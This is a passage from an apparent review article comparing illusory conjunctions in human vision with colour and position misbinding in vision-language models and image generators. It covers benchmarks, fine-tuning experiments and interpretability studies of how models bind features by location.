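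| 5, letter first | Same 20 | Learn the order only after the display | 5.4% |

Experiment 2 suggests that people have to attend to the digits, not just see them. But Henderson and McClelland also made the display fainter and cut its duration from 129 to 62 milliseconds to keep the task from becoming too easy. They acknowledge that these changes may have contributed to the result.

Experiments 3 and 5 tested whether people misbind because they forget the letter while reporting the digits. In experiment 3, the errors largely vanished when people reported the letter first, but they may also have paid less attention to the digits because they knew the order in advance. Experiment 5 prevented this by revealing the order after the display had gone. The errors remained when people reported the letter first, so forgetting during the digit reports can't be the full explanation. It may still contribute,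 because the errors were more common when people reported the digits first. People also took longer to answer when they reported the letter first, which left some time for forgetting in that condition too.

Henderson and McClelland found that only the target's position mattered, which was the most difficult result for the spotlight account to explain. If attention mixes the features inside a spotlight stretching between the digits, both letters should need to be inside it. In experiment 4, the estimated rate of misbinding was 3.5 points higher when the target was just inside a digit, on the side nearer the centre of the screen, than when it was just outside. Moving the other letter from one side of its digit to the other made no reliable difference, although the target could still take on that letter's colour when the two were in opposite halves of the display.

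Henderson and McClelland propose that attending to a digit casts a "shadow" towards the centre of vision. A letter in the shadow is harder to perceive as a whole, so people can see it in a colour from elsewhere. This explains why the target's position matters more than the other letter's, but they don't know how the shadow works or how far it extends. They also found some misbindings when the target was well outside the shadow. They used small samples and didn't correct for their many comparisons, but the effect of position is still fairly convincing because it appeared in experiments 1, 4 and 5, at least when people reported the digits first.

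Many other illusory conjunctions may result from crowding, the difficulty of identifying a shape that has others close to it, especially away from the centre of vision. Henderson and McClelland note that in most published experiments the letters were close enough together to cause crowding. People make these errors even without a second task. Ivry and Prinzmetal's versions without digits fit this explanation, since they had five tightly packed letters and some of the highest rates of misbinding. Crowding can't explain illusory conjunctions between letters on opposite sides of the display, which researchers have mostly found with brief displays and a competing task.

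### What people see and what they infer

An illusory conjunction could be something a person sees, a mistake in memory, or a conclusion drawn from an incomplete view. The experiments give mixed evidence on this. Five of Prinzmetal's 12 participants volunteered that they sometimes saw more than one plus or more than two strokes, although the experimenter had told them this never happened. This suggests that they saw some of the illusory pluses, since people who were guessing would have had little reason to mention extra ones.

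In an experiment by Hazeltine, Prinzmetal and Elliott, participants indicated where they had seen a target letter. When they misbound it, they tended to place it about halfway between the target and the letter that supplied the wrong feature. If they had seen the target clearly and guessed only its colour, they should have pointed to the target itself. In *The Function and Fallibility of Feature Integration*, Lins, Schneegans and colleagues reproduced the halfway placement with a model in which attention selects locations and features imprecisely, so a neighbouring letter can influence both the reported position and the reported colour.

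In contrast, Hann (1994), in *Perceived Quality and Number of Illusorily Combined Visual Features*, found evidence against features merging in perception. Participants looked for a plus among horizontal and vertical lines and, in some experiments, then counted the items. If a horizontal and a vertical line had merged into a plus, people should have counted one item fewer, but they didn't. They were also less confident about illusory pluses than about real ones. Hann found the same pattern with colour and shape.

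Lower confidence would make sense if people were inferring that a plus had been there. The counts could also mean that people copy a feature from one item to another without removing it from the first, so someone might see a red X and still see the red O. This would be a one-way misattribution, not a full swap. Most of the experiments above can't separate these possibilities because they ask about only one item.

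Memory complicates the question further because people always report what they saw after seeing it, as Cathleen Moore notes in the Psychonomic Society's *It all comes down to objects*. Estimates of swap errors, the equivalent mistakes in visual working memory, have the weaknesses described earlier. RM's errors are harder to attribute to memory if the letters stayed in view while he answered, but he had extensive brain damage.

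### What survives of the theory

Experiments with several kinds of task still support the basic finding that people report wrong combinations of features more often than random guessing predicts, although some of these extra errors may be informed guesses. There is also good evidence that location and attention affect the errors.

The claim that people must attend to one object at a time to bind its features faces stronger objections. Henderson and McClelland argue that people can normally process a few objects at once if the objects are far enough apart and nothing else demands attention. They suggest a weaker version of the theory, in which this parallel processing breaks down when a scene is overloaded or a competing task is too demanding. Moore gives one reason the strong version has been hard to refute. Misbinding during a second task supports the theory, but when people bind features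 correctly, its defenders can say that the task didn't fully occupy people's attention.

Two newer experiments that Moore describes avoid part of this problem. Dowd and Golomb (2020) had people attend to one place while looking at another, then move their eyes. Several coloured bars appeared, and people reported the colour and tilt of the bar at the attended place. They sometimes mixed its features with those of another bar, which now fell on the part of the retina where the attended place had been before the eye movement. Dowd and Golomb's analysis suggests that people briefly attended to both places, which would support a link between attention and binding without requiring a second task.

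Vul, Rieth and colleagues (2020) showed people objects with several parts, packed so densely that people couldn't reliably select a single object. People tended to keep the features of each part together but sometimes attached a part to the wrong object. This conflicts with the idea that all features are unbound until a person attends to the object. It also means that binding can succeed within a part but fail between the part and its object, so someone may know a part's colour and still be wrong about which object it belongs to.

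## Behavioural tests of vision-language models

Researchers first tested binding in vision-language models by rearranging captions. Most of this work concerned CLIP, a pair of networks that turn an image and a caption into one vector each and score the match by the vectors' similarity. In Winoground, a test that Thrush and colleagues published in 2022, a model has to match two photographs with two captions that use the same words in a different order. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) gives the example of "the dog chasing the cat" and its reverse. Models at the time of Winoground's release did little better than chance. Later in 2022, Yuksekgonul and colleagues concluded that CLIP and similar models often treat a caption as a "bag of words", so that changing the word order hardly changes the score, as would happen with an additive code.

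Later studies used different tests and models. In 2023, Hsieh and colleagues pointed out that the wrong captions in several tests were clumsy or implausible, so a model could reject them without using the image. Researchers also began testing models that answer in text, which they could ask about a particular object. Many of these models use CLIP's image network, but they usually take its patch vectors rather than its single summary vector. CLIP's failures at matching captions therefore don't show that the newer models will fail too.

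### When objects share features

In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) adapted several tasks from research on human vision to test GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the best models.

In one search task, the models had to say whether an image contained a green L. The other letters were red Ls and green Ts, so neither colour nor shape alone identified the target. Accuracy was about 90% with five objects and dropped substantially as the number rose towards 50. When the models only had to find a green circle among red circles, they made no mistakes with any number of objects.

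A model that relied on a list of features should often report a green L when there was none, because all the harder displays contained both "green" and "L". Campbell and colleagues' accuracy scores combine such false alarms with misses, but *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (Wick, 2026) separated the two in a similar task. Models looked for a red T among red Ls and black Ts. With 32 letters, GPT-4o was right on 50% of trials and o4-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, on 54%. They made almost no false alarms, so GPT-4o must have missed nearly every target.

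This counts against misbinding as the main explanation. Misbinding could hide a red T by giving it the black of a neighbouring letter, but it should also make black Ts appear red. Wick compares the misses to those of people who give up searching a crowded display and answer "no". Campbell and colleagues' models may have made different errors because they were told to describe every letter before answering, while Wick asked for a single word.

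The counting results are also difficult to interpret as binding errors. Campbell and colleagues showed the models between 1 and 20 objects, and accuracy fell sharply once there were about six. The models did best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects were identical. Campbell and colleagues attribute this to interference between similar representations. But in an image of eight red squares, there is no wrong way to pair the colours with the shapes. The models more likely fail to tell the squares apart, or lose track of which ones they have already counted.

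Campbell and colleagues' scene-description task comes closer to testing binding. The models listed the colour and shape of every object in scenes of 8 to 15 objects. The researchers counted the "feature triplets" in each scene. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, because one pair shares a colour and another pair shares a shape. A model that mixed up their features might report a yellow X. The models made more errors in scenes with more triplets, and also in scenes with more objects.

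Campbell and colleagues measured errors by edit distance, the number of changes needed to correct the model's list. This treats a misread colour the same as one taken from another object, so the result shows that errors increase when objects share features, but not how many are misbindings. A model also doesn't need a triplet to misbind, since a green X and a yellow triangle are enough to produce a yellow X. Triplets measure how much the objects resemble one another, which could cause other kinds of confusion.

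Performance on this task varied widely between models. In *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning* (2025), GPT-4o's descriptions of scenes with ten flat shapes had an average edit distance of 0.70, compared with 4.68 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Adding visual structure to the images reduced Claude's average to 3.12 but raised Llama 4's from 2.03 to 2.29.

In the last task, a visual analogy, models saw a source pair of objects and had to choose which of two other pairs had the same relations, such as "same shape, different colour". Campbell and colleagues showed all three pairs either in one image or in three separate images. They also asked the models simply to report the features and relations. Each cell in the table gives the figure for one image first, then the figure for separate images.

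| Model | Analogy | Relations within a pair | All features | One feature of one object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 91% → 99% | 80% → 91% | 85% → 100% | 95% → 98% |
| GPT-4o | 99% → 100% | 88% → 98% | 97% → 100% | 86% → 94% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% → 100% | 92% → 99% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini Ultra 1.5 | 56% → 60% | 84% → 89% | 100% → 100% | 81% → 83% |

Campbell and colleagues argue that models do badly on visual analogies because they struggle with scenes of several objects. GPT-4V's results fit this, but Gemini's don't. Gemini reported all the features correctly from a single image, yet its analogy score was close to the 50% expected from guessing, and separate images hardly helped, so its main difficulty was probably with the analogy itself. Even for GPT-4V, separate images do more than prevent misbinding, because they also show which objects belong to the same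 pair.

Huang and colleagues describe a similar 2024 finding by Zhang and colleagues, who used Raven matrices, the grids of shapes found in intelligence tests. When asked to describe one block of the grid, models mixed in elements from neighbouring blocks. Presenting the blocks as separate images greatly reduced these errors.

### Colours taken from other objects

Xu and colleagues counted misbindings directly. Their benchmark has 9,580 questions about 1,773 objects in 524 photographs, and it asks four kinds of question about a row of similar objects:

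- What colour is the leftmost car?
- Where is the red car?
- What colour is the car to the right of the red car?
- Is the middle car red?

The table gives their results. A misbinding is a wrong answer that matches another object's colour or position. The last two columns compare the misbinding rate for the whole photograph with the rate after the researchers cropped it to the object they asked about. These columns cover only the first and third kinds of question, which ask for a colour.

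| Model | Accuracy | Misbinding rate | Misbindings as share of errors | Colour questions, whole photo | Colour questions, cropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54.4% | 34.0% | 75% | 34.3% | 15.2% |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 71.2% | 19.0% | 66% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 72.3% | 18.6% | 67% | 20.6% | 15.6% |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.7% | 14.0% | 60% | 13.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 75.9% | 13.7% | 57% | 14.6% | 12.7% |
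| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 81.5% | 9.3% | 50% | 8.9% | 10.0% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 80.1% | 5.8% | 29% | 7.2% | 9.0% |

Xu and colleagues didn't correct these rates for guessing, and on some of their questions a guess can very easily count as a misbinding. If a model has to say where the red car is in a row of three cars, any wrong position it picks belongs to another car and so counts as a misbinding. On the questions about neighbours, a model asked for the colour of the car to the right of the red car might repeat "red" from the question, which would count as a misbinding from an adjacent object. This could account for part of the preference for neighbours that Xu and colleagues report.

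On the colour questions alone, misbindings make up 66% of LLaVA-1.5's errors, 34% of Qwen3-VL-Plus's and 25% of Gemini's. Some of these errors would match another object's colour by chance. The objects in each row all have different colours, and typically about 2.5 of the possible wrong answers are colours of other objects. If a model guessed evenly among eleven common colours, about a quarter of its wrong answers would match one of them. Gemini's errors could therefore be ordinary mistakes about colour, but LLaVA-1.5's match other objects far too often for that.

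The cropped photographs offer a better correction, although Xu and colleagues didn't use them for this purpose. A model can't take a colour from a car that is out of view, so if its answer still matches that car, it has probably misjudged the colour or guessed. Cropping reduced LLaVA-1.5's misbinding rate by 19 percentage points, MiniCPM's by 11 and LLaVA-OneVision's by 5. The reductions for Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 were too small to distinguish from zero, though a looser crop did reduce Qwen2.5-VL's rate by a reliable 3 points. Gemini's and Qwen3-VL-Plus's rates rose slightly. On this evidence, most of the apparent misbindings of the four more accurate models are errors of another kind.

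This correction is rough. Some crops still contained part of a neighbouring object, and cropping may cause new errors by removing useful context. Xu and colleagues also had to reword the questions, because "third from the left" doesn't identify a car when only one is visible. The model therefore doesn't have to find the right car in the cropped version. In the full image, LLaVA-1.5 may have identified every car's colour correctly and then answered about the wrong car. That mistake would be in linking the car to its position in the row, not to its colour.

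Xu and colleagues also asked the five open models to list every object and its colour from left to right before answering. This cut InternVL3's misbinding rate from 14.0% to 9.7% and MiniCPM's from 19.0% to 15.5%, so these two models could evidently work out some pairings they got wrong when answering directly. But the longer instructions lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 54% to 32%.

### Does training on wrong answers help?

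A common remedy for binding errors is to train models on hard negatives, which are wrong answers that differ from the right one in a single detail. NegCLIP, a version of CLIP from Yuksekgonul and colleagues, popularised the method. Chodavarapu tested the method on three open models that answer in text, using a benchmark of 2,860 multiple-choice questions about colours, positions, numbers of objects, and how a part or item of clothing relates to its owner.

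Each of the 105 colour questions in the test set had two wrong options, another object's colour and an unrelated colour, which allow a simple correction for guessing. A model that guesses should choose the other object's colour no more often than the unrelated one, so any excess suggests misbinding.

| Model | Colour accuracy | Chose another object's colour | Chose an unrelated colour | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
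| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 56% | 29 | 17 | 12 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79% | 17 | 5 | 12 |
| Idefics2-8B | 77% | 15 | 9 | 6 |

By this estimate, the models misbound colours on 6% to 11% of questions. In 62% to 77% of their errors, the models chose the other object's colour, but this tendency was statistically reliable only for LLaVA-NeXT. The true misbinding rate could be higher, because the benchmark substituted a random colour when an image had no second coloured object.

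It could also be lower, because one wrong colour may be more plausible than the other. Chodavarapu checked this by replacing the photographs with a blank gray image. With the original instructions, the models then chose the two wrong colours about equally often. With a second set of instructions, LLaVA-1.5 and Idefics2 chose the other object's colour in 58% and 59% of their errors.

The same problem is clearer in questions about position, where one wrong option reverses the relation, for instance by placing the person to the left of the car instead of the right. Under the second instructions, Idefics2 chose the reversed relation in 64% of its errors with the photograph and 66% with only the gray image. Chodavarapu concludes that a preference for the closer wrong answer is partly a language habit and so isn't specific evidence of misbinding.

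For the training experiment, Chodavarapu fine-tuned each model to give the right answer a higher score than the two hard negatives. The first version had a serious flaw, because 97% of the tokens it scored were placeholders for the image and not part of the answer. A corrected version, which scored only the answers, gave these results:

| Measure | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Idefics2-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
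| All questions in the benchmark | 48.5% → 51.1% | 53.0% → 59.8% | 52.2% → 52.6% |
| The same questions with a gray image | 39.2% → 44.6% | 39.0% → 42.6% | 45.9% → 48.8% |
| Position questions from CV-Bench, a separate benchmark | 57.6% → 60.8% | 62.8% → 85.9% | 63.8% → 69.8% |

Only LLaVA-NeXT improved reliably on the benchmark itself, and its accuracy on colour questions stayed at 79.0%, while LLaVA-1.5's went from 73.3% to 72.4%. LLaVA-1.5 also gained more with the gray image than with the photographs, which suggests that it learned more about which answers to expect than about how to use the image.

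The gains on CV-Bench are more impressive, especially for LLaVA-NeXT, but they came mainly from training on questions about position. When Chodavarapu left those questions out, LLaVA-NeXT gained 3.3 points instead of 23.1, and LLaVA-1.5 gained nothing. Training LLaVA-NeXT only on questions whose answer was "left" or "right" also improved its performance on "above" and "below" questions, which suggests that it learned something general about position. The improvement on "above" and "below" was about two thirds of what it gained there when trained on the full set of position questions.

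But the gains depended heavily on the multiple-choice format. On true-or-false statements about position, they were about 3 points at most. As a side effect, LLaVA-1.5's share of "yes" answers rose from 43% to 62% on a test where half the objects asked about were absent.

The hard negatives themselves may not have caused the improvements. LLaVA-1.5 scored 51.3% on the benchmark after ordinary training on the correct answers alone, and 51.5% after the full method in the same experiment. Chodavarapu's results therefore give no sign that training on hard negatives removes colour misbindings, although training on questions about position can improve answers to such questions. All three models are small by current standards, and larger ones may respond differently.

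### Image generators

Image generators also misbind features, an error often called attribute leakage. A prompt for a woman in a red coat and a man in a blue hat may produce a man in a red coat. Campbell and colleagues asked four image generators, including DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion Ultra, for scenes with several objects. As with the descriptions, human raters found more errors when the objects in the prompt had more feature triplets.

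In *MultiBind*, Tian, Mao and colleagues (2026) measured how often newer systems mix up people. They asked six generators to recreate 508 real photographs of two to four people, using a reference picture of each person, a background and a detailed prompt. They then compared every generated person with every person in the original. Two people in black jackets already look alike, so Tian and colleagues subtracted the similarity present in the original photograph. They counted a generated person as confused with someone else if the remaining similarity to that person passed a threshold based on human judgements.

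The best systems rarely mixed up people's general appearance, which includes their clothes. Google's Nano Banana Pro did so for 3.4% of people and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 for 4.7%, compared with 37.5% for the open model Qwen-Image-Edit. The two best systems mixed up faces more often, at about 13% each. Qwen-Image-Edit cleanly swapped people's appearances in 23% of its images.

Generated faces can also blend two people, an error that a one-word answer can't show. Seedream 4.5, a model from ByteDance, confused 36% of faces even though only 12% had lost their resemblance to the right person. Many of its faces resembled both the right person and someone else. By contrast, HunyuanImage-3 often produced faces that resembled nobody in the photograph. Tian and colleagues call this drift, which is a different error from misbinding.

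### The strongest current models

Newer models do far better on tasks that the models of 2024 failed. In Wick's displays of 32 letters, where GPT-4o was at chance, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were each right on 98% of trials. They were also nearly perfect at finding a black T among black Ls, which requires detecting how the two strokes of each letter fit together. When they had to count one to four Ts among the Ls, Claude gave the exact number on 97% of trials and GPT-5.5 on 99%.

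The models didn't always need to reason at length to do this. When a red T was present among red Ls and black Ts, GPT-5.5 used about five more reasoning tokens for each extra letter, but Claude typically used only about five in total. Wick's test had 50 trials per display size, so it can't rule out an error rate of a few percent. Unlike Xu and colleagues, Wick didn't ask about one particular object.

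In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested even newer models on 544 questions that are easy for people and come in groups of four variants. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% correctly on a single try, Gemini 4 Carbon 95.6% and Claude Fable 5.2 93.4%. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times in a row. For the vision groups, the estimates were 90% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 70% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 62% for Claude Fable 5.2. These scores probably understate how reliable the models are in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had answered incorrectly.

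Across all 18 models, visual perception errors accounted for 73% of wrong answers. The largest groups were mistakes about a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounts (23%). Kelly and colleagues have no category for misbinding, so some of these errors may be misbindings. In 40% of the cases where a model failed a question, its answer was off by one or had a single wrong element, as it would if the model misbound one colour in a list.

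One group of questions does require binding. These questions are about words whose letters have different colours. One, for example, asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Several models from different companies got this wrong. A model might give the colour of a neighbouring letter because it misbound the colours, but it might also have miscounted the letters or misread the word. To tell these causes apart, researchers would need to ask for the letter as well as its colour and check how often the wrong colour came from a neighbour.

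More reasoning helped little with questions about colour and counting. Averaged over the 18 models, raising the reasoning effort from low to high improved consistency by 4.9 points on colour and 1.9 points on counting objects, compared with 26 points on tasks such as reversing a string of letters. If the models were misbinding colours, thinking for longer usually didn't correct the mistake.

None of these results gives a misbinding rate for GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2. *What do MLLMs know about 'Waldo'?* (2026) introduces a test better suited to measuring that rate. The test uses crowded scenes with many similar objects and multiple-choice questions in which every attribute has to belong to the same object.

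## Whether vision models fail for the same reasons people do

People and vision-language models both sometimes attribute one object's colour to another. Campbell and colleagues argue that the models fail much like people who have to answer at a glance. If so, research on human vision could help explain the models' mistakes. But two systems can make the same error for different reasons, so the comparison needs evidence about what causes the errors, as well as the errors themselves.

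*The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (Savietto, Campbell et al., 2026) tested whether three open models make more mistakes when objects resemble each other. *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (Budny, Ghods et al., 2025) compared the accuracy of four models with the time people needed for the same tasks. The table shows these results and those from earlier sections alongside the human findings.

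| Finding in people | Result in models | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| They misbind more often than random guessing predicts | Clear in three of the seven models that Xu and colleagues tested, weak in the four most accurate | Matched in weaker models |
| They misbind similar colours and similar letters more often | Three open models make more search errors when another object resembles the target (Savietto and colleagues) | Partly matched |
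| They misbind unattended letters only when the letters are close together | Models mostly borrow from the next object in a row, but Xu and colleagues recorded order, not distance | Untested |
| They search crowded displays more slowly but stay accurate | Older models lose accuracy; some reasoning models stay accurate and use more tokens (Wick) | Matched in some reasoning models |
| They misbind less when they can attend to one object | Cropping the photograph helps the same three models | Matched in weaker models |
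| They misbind more during a second task | No comparable test | Untested |
| Each extra item slows them more when the target is absent | GPT-5.5's reasoning follows this pattern in one search task and reverses it in another (Wick) | Mixed |

The two matches between weaker models and people aren't independent. The drop in errors after cropping is the evidence both that these models misbind more than guessing predicts and that they benefit from seeing one object at a time.

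### Similar objects and crowded displays

Savietto and colleagues first measured how similar a model's representations of different objects are. For each combination of colour and shape, such as a purple heart, they averaged the model's vectors over images of that object alone and subtracted the model's overall average. They then showed the model 2 to 40 shapes and asked whether a purple heart was among them. Accuracy was lower when the closest match among the other shapes was more similar to the target. The correlation between this similarity and accuracy ranged from −0.90 to −0.97 when the target was present and from −0.69 to −0.88 when it was absent.

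The models missed some purple hearts and also reported purple hearts in images with only, for instance, a purple star and a blue heart. Misbinding predicts false alarms of this kind. GPT-4o made hardly any false alarms in Wick's displays, so the models may differ in how they fail, or the two tests may encourage different answers.

The correlations overstate how well similarity predicts a single answer, because Savietto and colleagues calculated accuracy for groups of images, not single images. An image with 40 shapes is also more likely than one with 5 to contain a close match to the target, so some of the apparent effect of similarity could come from the number of shapes.

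In the models, the similarity between two objects depended mainly on whether they shared a colour or shape. This is closer to Treisman and Schmidt's finding that people say "yes" more often when both features of the target are present in different letters than to the similarity effect that Ivry and Prinzmetal found in people with colours such as red and orange. Savietto and colleagues did find that similar hues have similar vectors, which suggests that a model should confuse red and orange objects more often than red and green ones, but they didn't test this. In their other task, the model had to choose which of several labelled squares was closest in colour to a sample, and it could get that wrong without misbinding anything.

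Budny and colleagues compared how people and models handle harder visual tasks. In one task, they had to find the odd one out among six geometric figures. The task covered 37 concepts, such as parallel lines or right angles, and the longer people took over a concept, the less accurate the models were (a correlation of −0.73). In another task, they counted up to eight shapes. When the shapes overlapped, people became slower and slightly less accurate, while the models' accuracy fell much more. The models did better with overlapping shapes if each had its own colour. Budny and colleagues had predicted this because they thought a model can keep track of objects in its written reasoning only if it can name them separately.

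They conclude that the models lack the human ability to work through an image step by step. The results fit that account, but they don't show that binding in particular is the problem. Finding the odd figure doesn't require matching colours with shapes, and tasks that are hard for people may be hard for models for many reasons.

More recent models can also trade effort for accuracy. Wick compared models' reasoning token counts with human reaction times from about 76,000 trials in an earlier study, in which people looked for as long as they liked and were right about 98% of the time. Across 16 combinations of task, display size and target presence, GPT-5.5's token counts had a correlation of 0.73 with the reaction times. For Claude Opus 4.8, which hardly reasoned on these tasks, the correlation was 0.21 and could have been due to chance.

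People and models match less closely in the finer details. When people look for a target defined by both colour and shape, each extra item adds about 26 milliseconds if the target is absent and 9 if it is present. Wick emphasises that GPT-5.5 reverses this order when it searches for a red T, using 2.9 extra tokens per item if the target is absent and 5.0 if it is present. But with black Ts and Ls, the figures were 12.5 and 3.8, the same order as in people, so the reversal may be specific to the red T task.

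Claude Opus 4.8 also made an error that people would be unlikely to make. When shown only vertical bars and asked whether any was tilted, it wrongly said yes on 49 of 100 trials. People see a tilted bar among vertical ones almost at once, so they should find it easy to tell when there isn't one. The model's error can't be misbinding, because no bar in the display was tilted.

### How a model finds an object by its location

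Comparing answers can only go so far, and with open models researchers can look for the cause inside. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, did so with Qwen2-VL-7B. They gave it an image of several coloured shapes and a caption that described all but one of them, which the model had to complete. They found that it does this in three steps, each of which depends on a different group of attention heads, the units that carry out attention within a layer:

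1. In layers 15 to 17, at the words for each object in the caption, heads find the matching image patches and retrieve the object's location.
2. In layers 18 to 21, at the last word of the caption, heads work out the location of the object that the caption hasn't described.
3. In layers 21 to 27, heads use this location to find the right patches and retrieve the object's colour and shape.

Assouel and colleagues call the representation of a location a position ID. It works like the tags described earlier, except that it stands for a place in the image. The model can go from the word "square" to a location and from that location to "red", so it doesn't need a "red square" unit to connect the two.

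They tested the second step by patching. Using an image of two objects, they replaced each attention head's output at the caption's last word with its output from a run in which the objects had swapped places. Patching certain heads pushed the model towards the colour of the object that the caption had already described. This is expected if those heads carry a location, because the location from the swapped run is where the already-described object sits in the original image.

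Assouel and colleagues ran a more direct test by editing the keys, the vectors that attention compares with a query to set how much weight each position gets. They averaged the difference between the keys at two locations over many images, which left mostly information about location. In a new image with four objects, they added this difference to the keys of one object and subtracted it from those of another. When asked for the colour of one of the two, the model gave the other's colour 93% to 99% of the time, depending on the pair, if the swap was made in layers 21 to 28. Changing the location information was therefore enough to cause misbinding. For example, the model would output "blue" for the square in an image of a red square and a blue circle.

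To see whether this also happens naturally, Assouel and colleagues compared images with many different colours and shapes with images that used every combination of a few, such as a 3 × 3 grid of objects in three colours and three shapes. With the repeated features, the model's position IDs were weaker and it named the missing object less accurately. The researchers then replaced the vector at the last word in layer 18 with the average from images with varied features in which the missing object was in the same place.

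| Grid | Varied features | Shared features | Shared features, after the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 4 × 4 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

The replacement recovered about half of the lost accuracy, which is good evidence that poor location information causes some of the errors. But the researchers chose an average for the right location, which in effect gave the model the missing object's location. The result shows that the model often picked the wrong object, not that it mixed up that object's colour and shape. It may have picked the wrong object because it failed to use colour and shape together, for example if the caption's "red square" led it to a red circle. Assouel and colleagues scored only whether answers were right, so they can't say how many of the errors were misbindings. They also don't know why shared features weaken the position IDs.

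Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, found a similar sequence in five models from three families. They showed each model three objects in a row or column and asked about one object by its position relative to another. In Qwen2-VL-7B, patching the final vector in layers 20 to 22 transferred the object's place in the order, so the model named whatever was at that place in the current image. From layer 23 onwards, it transferred the colour itself.

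Cui and colleagues also found that the location information comes mostly from the vision encoder, the network that first turns the image into vectors. The language model adds its own location signal, which plays a smaller part. Probes trained to read an object's place from its own patches also worked on the empty background, where their predictions formed stripes in line with the objects. They interpret this as evidence that background patches encode the order of nearby objects, but the stripes could also arise if each patch encodes only its own position in the image.

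The models use whatever information the patches encode. When Cui and colleagues amplified the encoder's location signal across the whole image, the models corrected up to 55% of their earlier mistakes on natural photographs. These mistakes were about how objects were arranged, so the result doesn't show that amplifying the signal would stop a model from giving a car the colour of a neighbouring object.

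The strongest parallel with people in this evidence is the role of location. In feature integration theory, a master map of locations connects an object's features. The patient RM, who had trouble locating things, often gave letters each other's colours, and Qwen2-VL-7B does the same when researchers swap its location tags. However, this similarity in role is little evidence of how either system uses location to connect features, or why an undamaged system sometimes connects them wrongly.

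### Teaching a model to point

If people avoid misbinding by attending to objects one at a time, models might be able to learn the same strategy. Haputhanthri and colleagues studied a version called pointing, in which a model writes the coordinates of each object in turn before it answers.

They first asked why a model might need it. As described earlier, an additive code fitted Qwen2.5-VL-7B's vectors for single objects better than a conjunctive one (correlations of 0.93 and 0.63). The same was true of the other two models, LLaVA-1.5 (0.83 and 0.56) and Gemma-3-12B (0.62 and 0.46). Each image contained only one object, so the analysis shows that the models reuse features but doesn't show that the features interfere.

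Qwen2.5-VL's attention tends to fall mainly on shapes that share a feature with the target, which Haputhanthri and colleagues interpret as the cause of binding errors. But people also focus on such shapes when they search well. According to guided search, a theory that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues developed from Treisman's, people looking for a red T save time by considering mostly red things. The attention averages also don't separate the images that the model got right from those it got wrong, so they can't show that attention to these shapes led to errors.

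Haputhanthri and colleagues examined whether a model that points in its text also searches the image one object at a time. They used Molmo-7B, an open model trained to point. As the model wrote each pair of coordinates, its attention settled on the corresponding object, most precisely in layer 19. When the researchers replaced the attention pattern for one object with the pattern for another, the model tended to write the other object's coordinates. This effect also peaked in layer 19, where it came from a small set of heads that they call search heads. They found similar heads in Qwen2.5-VL. Preventing a few of these heads from attending to the image sharply reduced that model's accuracy, while doing the same to randomly chosen heads made little difference.

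Molmo also tracked its progress through the sequence. When the researchers made it attend to a later object, it continued from there and skipped the ones in between. When they made it attend to an earlier object, it resumed where it had left off instead of counting again from that object.

Finally, two versions of Qwen2.5-VL were trained on 2,000 search images of 50 shapes each. One gave only the answer, and the other first listed the coordinates, shape and colour of each object. Both learned to find a single target almost perfectly, even for combinations of colour and shape that hadn't been targets in training. When the images contained more targets, which should make the task easier, only the version that listed the objects remained accurate. Training also made this version attend more to the target and much less to the other shapes.

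The test by Haputhanthri and colleagues doesn't support their conclusion that pointing eliminates binding errors. The version that answered directly had no trouble with one target among 49 similar shapes, where misbinding is most likely. It failed on images with many targets, including those in which all 50 shapes were the target, such as a green T, and there was nothing to misbind. As the researchers suggest, the model had probably learned a shortcut that worked only for single targets.

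Their counting results have the same problem. They trained both versions on images with up to 10 objects and tested them on images with 11 to 15. The version that answered directly fell to 0% accuracy there, but its training had never required an answer above 10, while the version that pointed could count the points it had listed.

Pointing seems to help models learn a procedure that works in new situations. Models did best when they wrote the coordinates just before describing each object, and worse when they described the object first or wrote dots in place of the coordinates. This suggests that the gain comes from more than writing a longer answer. In feature integration theory, people also choose a location before reading off its features, and Assouel and colleagues found the same order inside Qwen2-VL-7B. Researchers could test whether pointing reduces misbinding by giving the trained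 models Xu and colleagues' questions and counting the borrowed colours.

### How far the analogy goes

Most of the human experiments showed a display for a fraction of a second, and many gave people a second task. A model has the whole image throughout, and the vectors for the patches remain available while it answers, so it doesn't forget the image. *What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision-Language Models* (Frontera Del Valle, 2026) checked this with Qwen3-VL-4B and images of four coloured squares. The model named the colour at a given location correctly 84.4% of the time when the question came with the image, and 85.0% when the question came later and the model had only its stored activations. So fading memory, which may explain some human errors, probably doesn't explain the model's.

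Campbell and colleagues' comparison works better if it is about processing steps rather than viewing time. A model that answers in one word has a fixed number of layers to process every object, much as a person who gets only a glimpse can't move their attention from item to item. If so, extra steps should help, and sometimes they do: InternVL3 misbound less after listing the objects. But listing didn't help LLaVA-1.5, and Kelly and colleagues found that longer reasoning made little difference on questions about colour. Claude Opus 4.8 searched accurately with hardly any reasoning, which shows that a model can handle many objects without examining them one by one in text.

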